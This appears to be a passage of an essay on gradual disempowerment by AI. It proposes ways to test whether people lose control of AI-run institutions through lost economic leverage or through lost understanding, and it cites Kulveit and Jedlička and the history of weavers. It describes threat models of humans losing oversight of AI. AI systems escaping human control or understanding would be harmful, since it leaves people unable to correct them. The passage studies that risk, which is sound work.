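One such prediction is that people whom nobody needs, and who have no votes, property, enforceable rights or means of revolt, will not keep their income and influence for long. If several groups in that position did well for decades, the account would be wrong about leverage. To test this fairly, researchers would have to measure how much others depend on a group, and do so before the group's fortunes change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that could help, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems.

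The combined account would greatly overstate the importance of understanding if people kept control of AI-run institutions for many years without being able to follow the institutions' decisions, either directly or through experts they trusted. For example, voters might repeatedly get a government to reverse policies that no person could explain.

Evidence could also favour the comprehension account. Suppose a company needs a regulator's approval to release a product, and the regulator has enough staff and legal authority to refuse. If the regulator still approves harmful products because its staff cannot follow the AI systems that design them, it will have lost control through a lack of understanding, even though it kept its leverage. Many such cases would suggest that the craft workers' history is a misleading guide to AI.

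The order of events may already be different with AI. The weavers understood the loom and then lost their livelihood, but nobody has ever fully understood a large AI model, and companies still need the people who build it. If those people lose control of AI while they are still hard to replace, the combined account has the two losses in the wrong order. Comparing countries could provide another test. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems, so researchers could study places where workers face similar AI systems but have different political rights, or different access to explanations of what those systems do.
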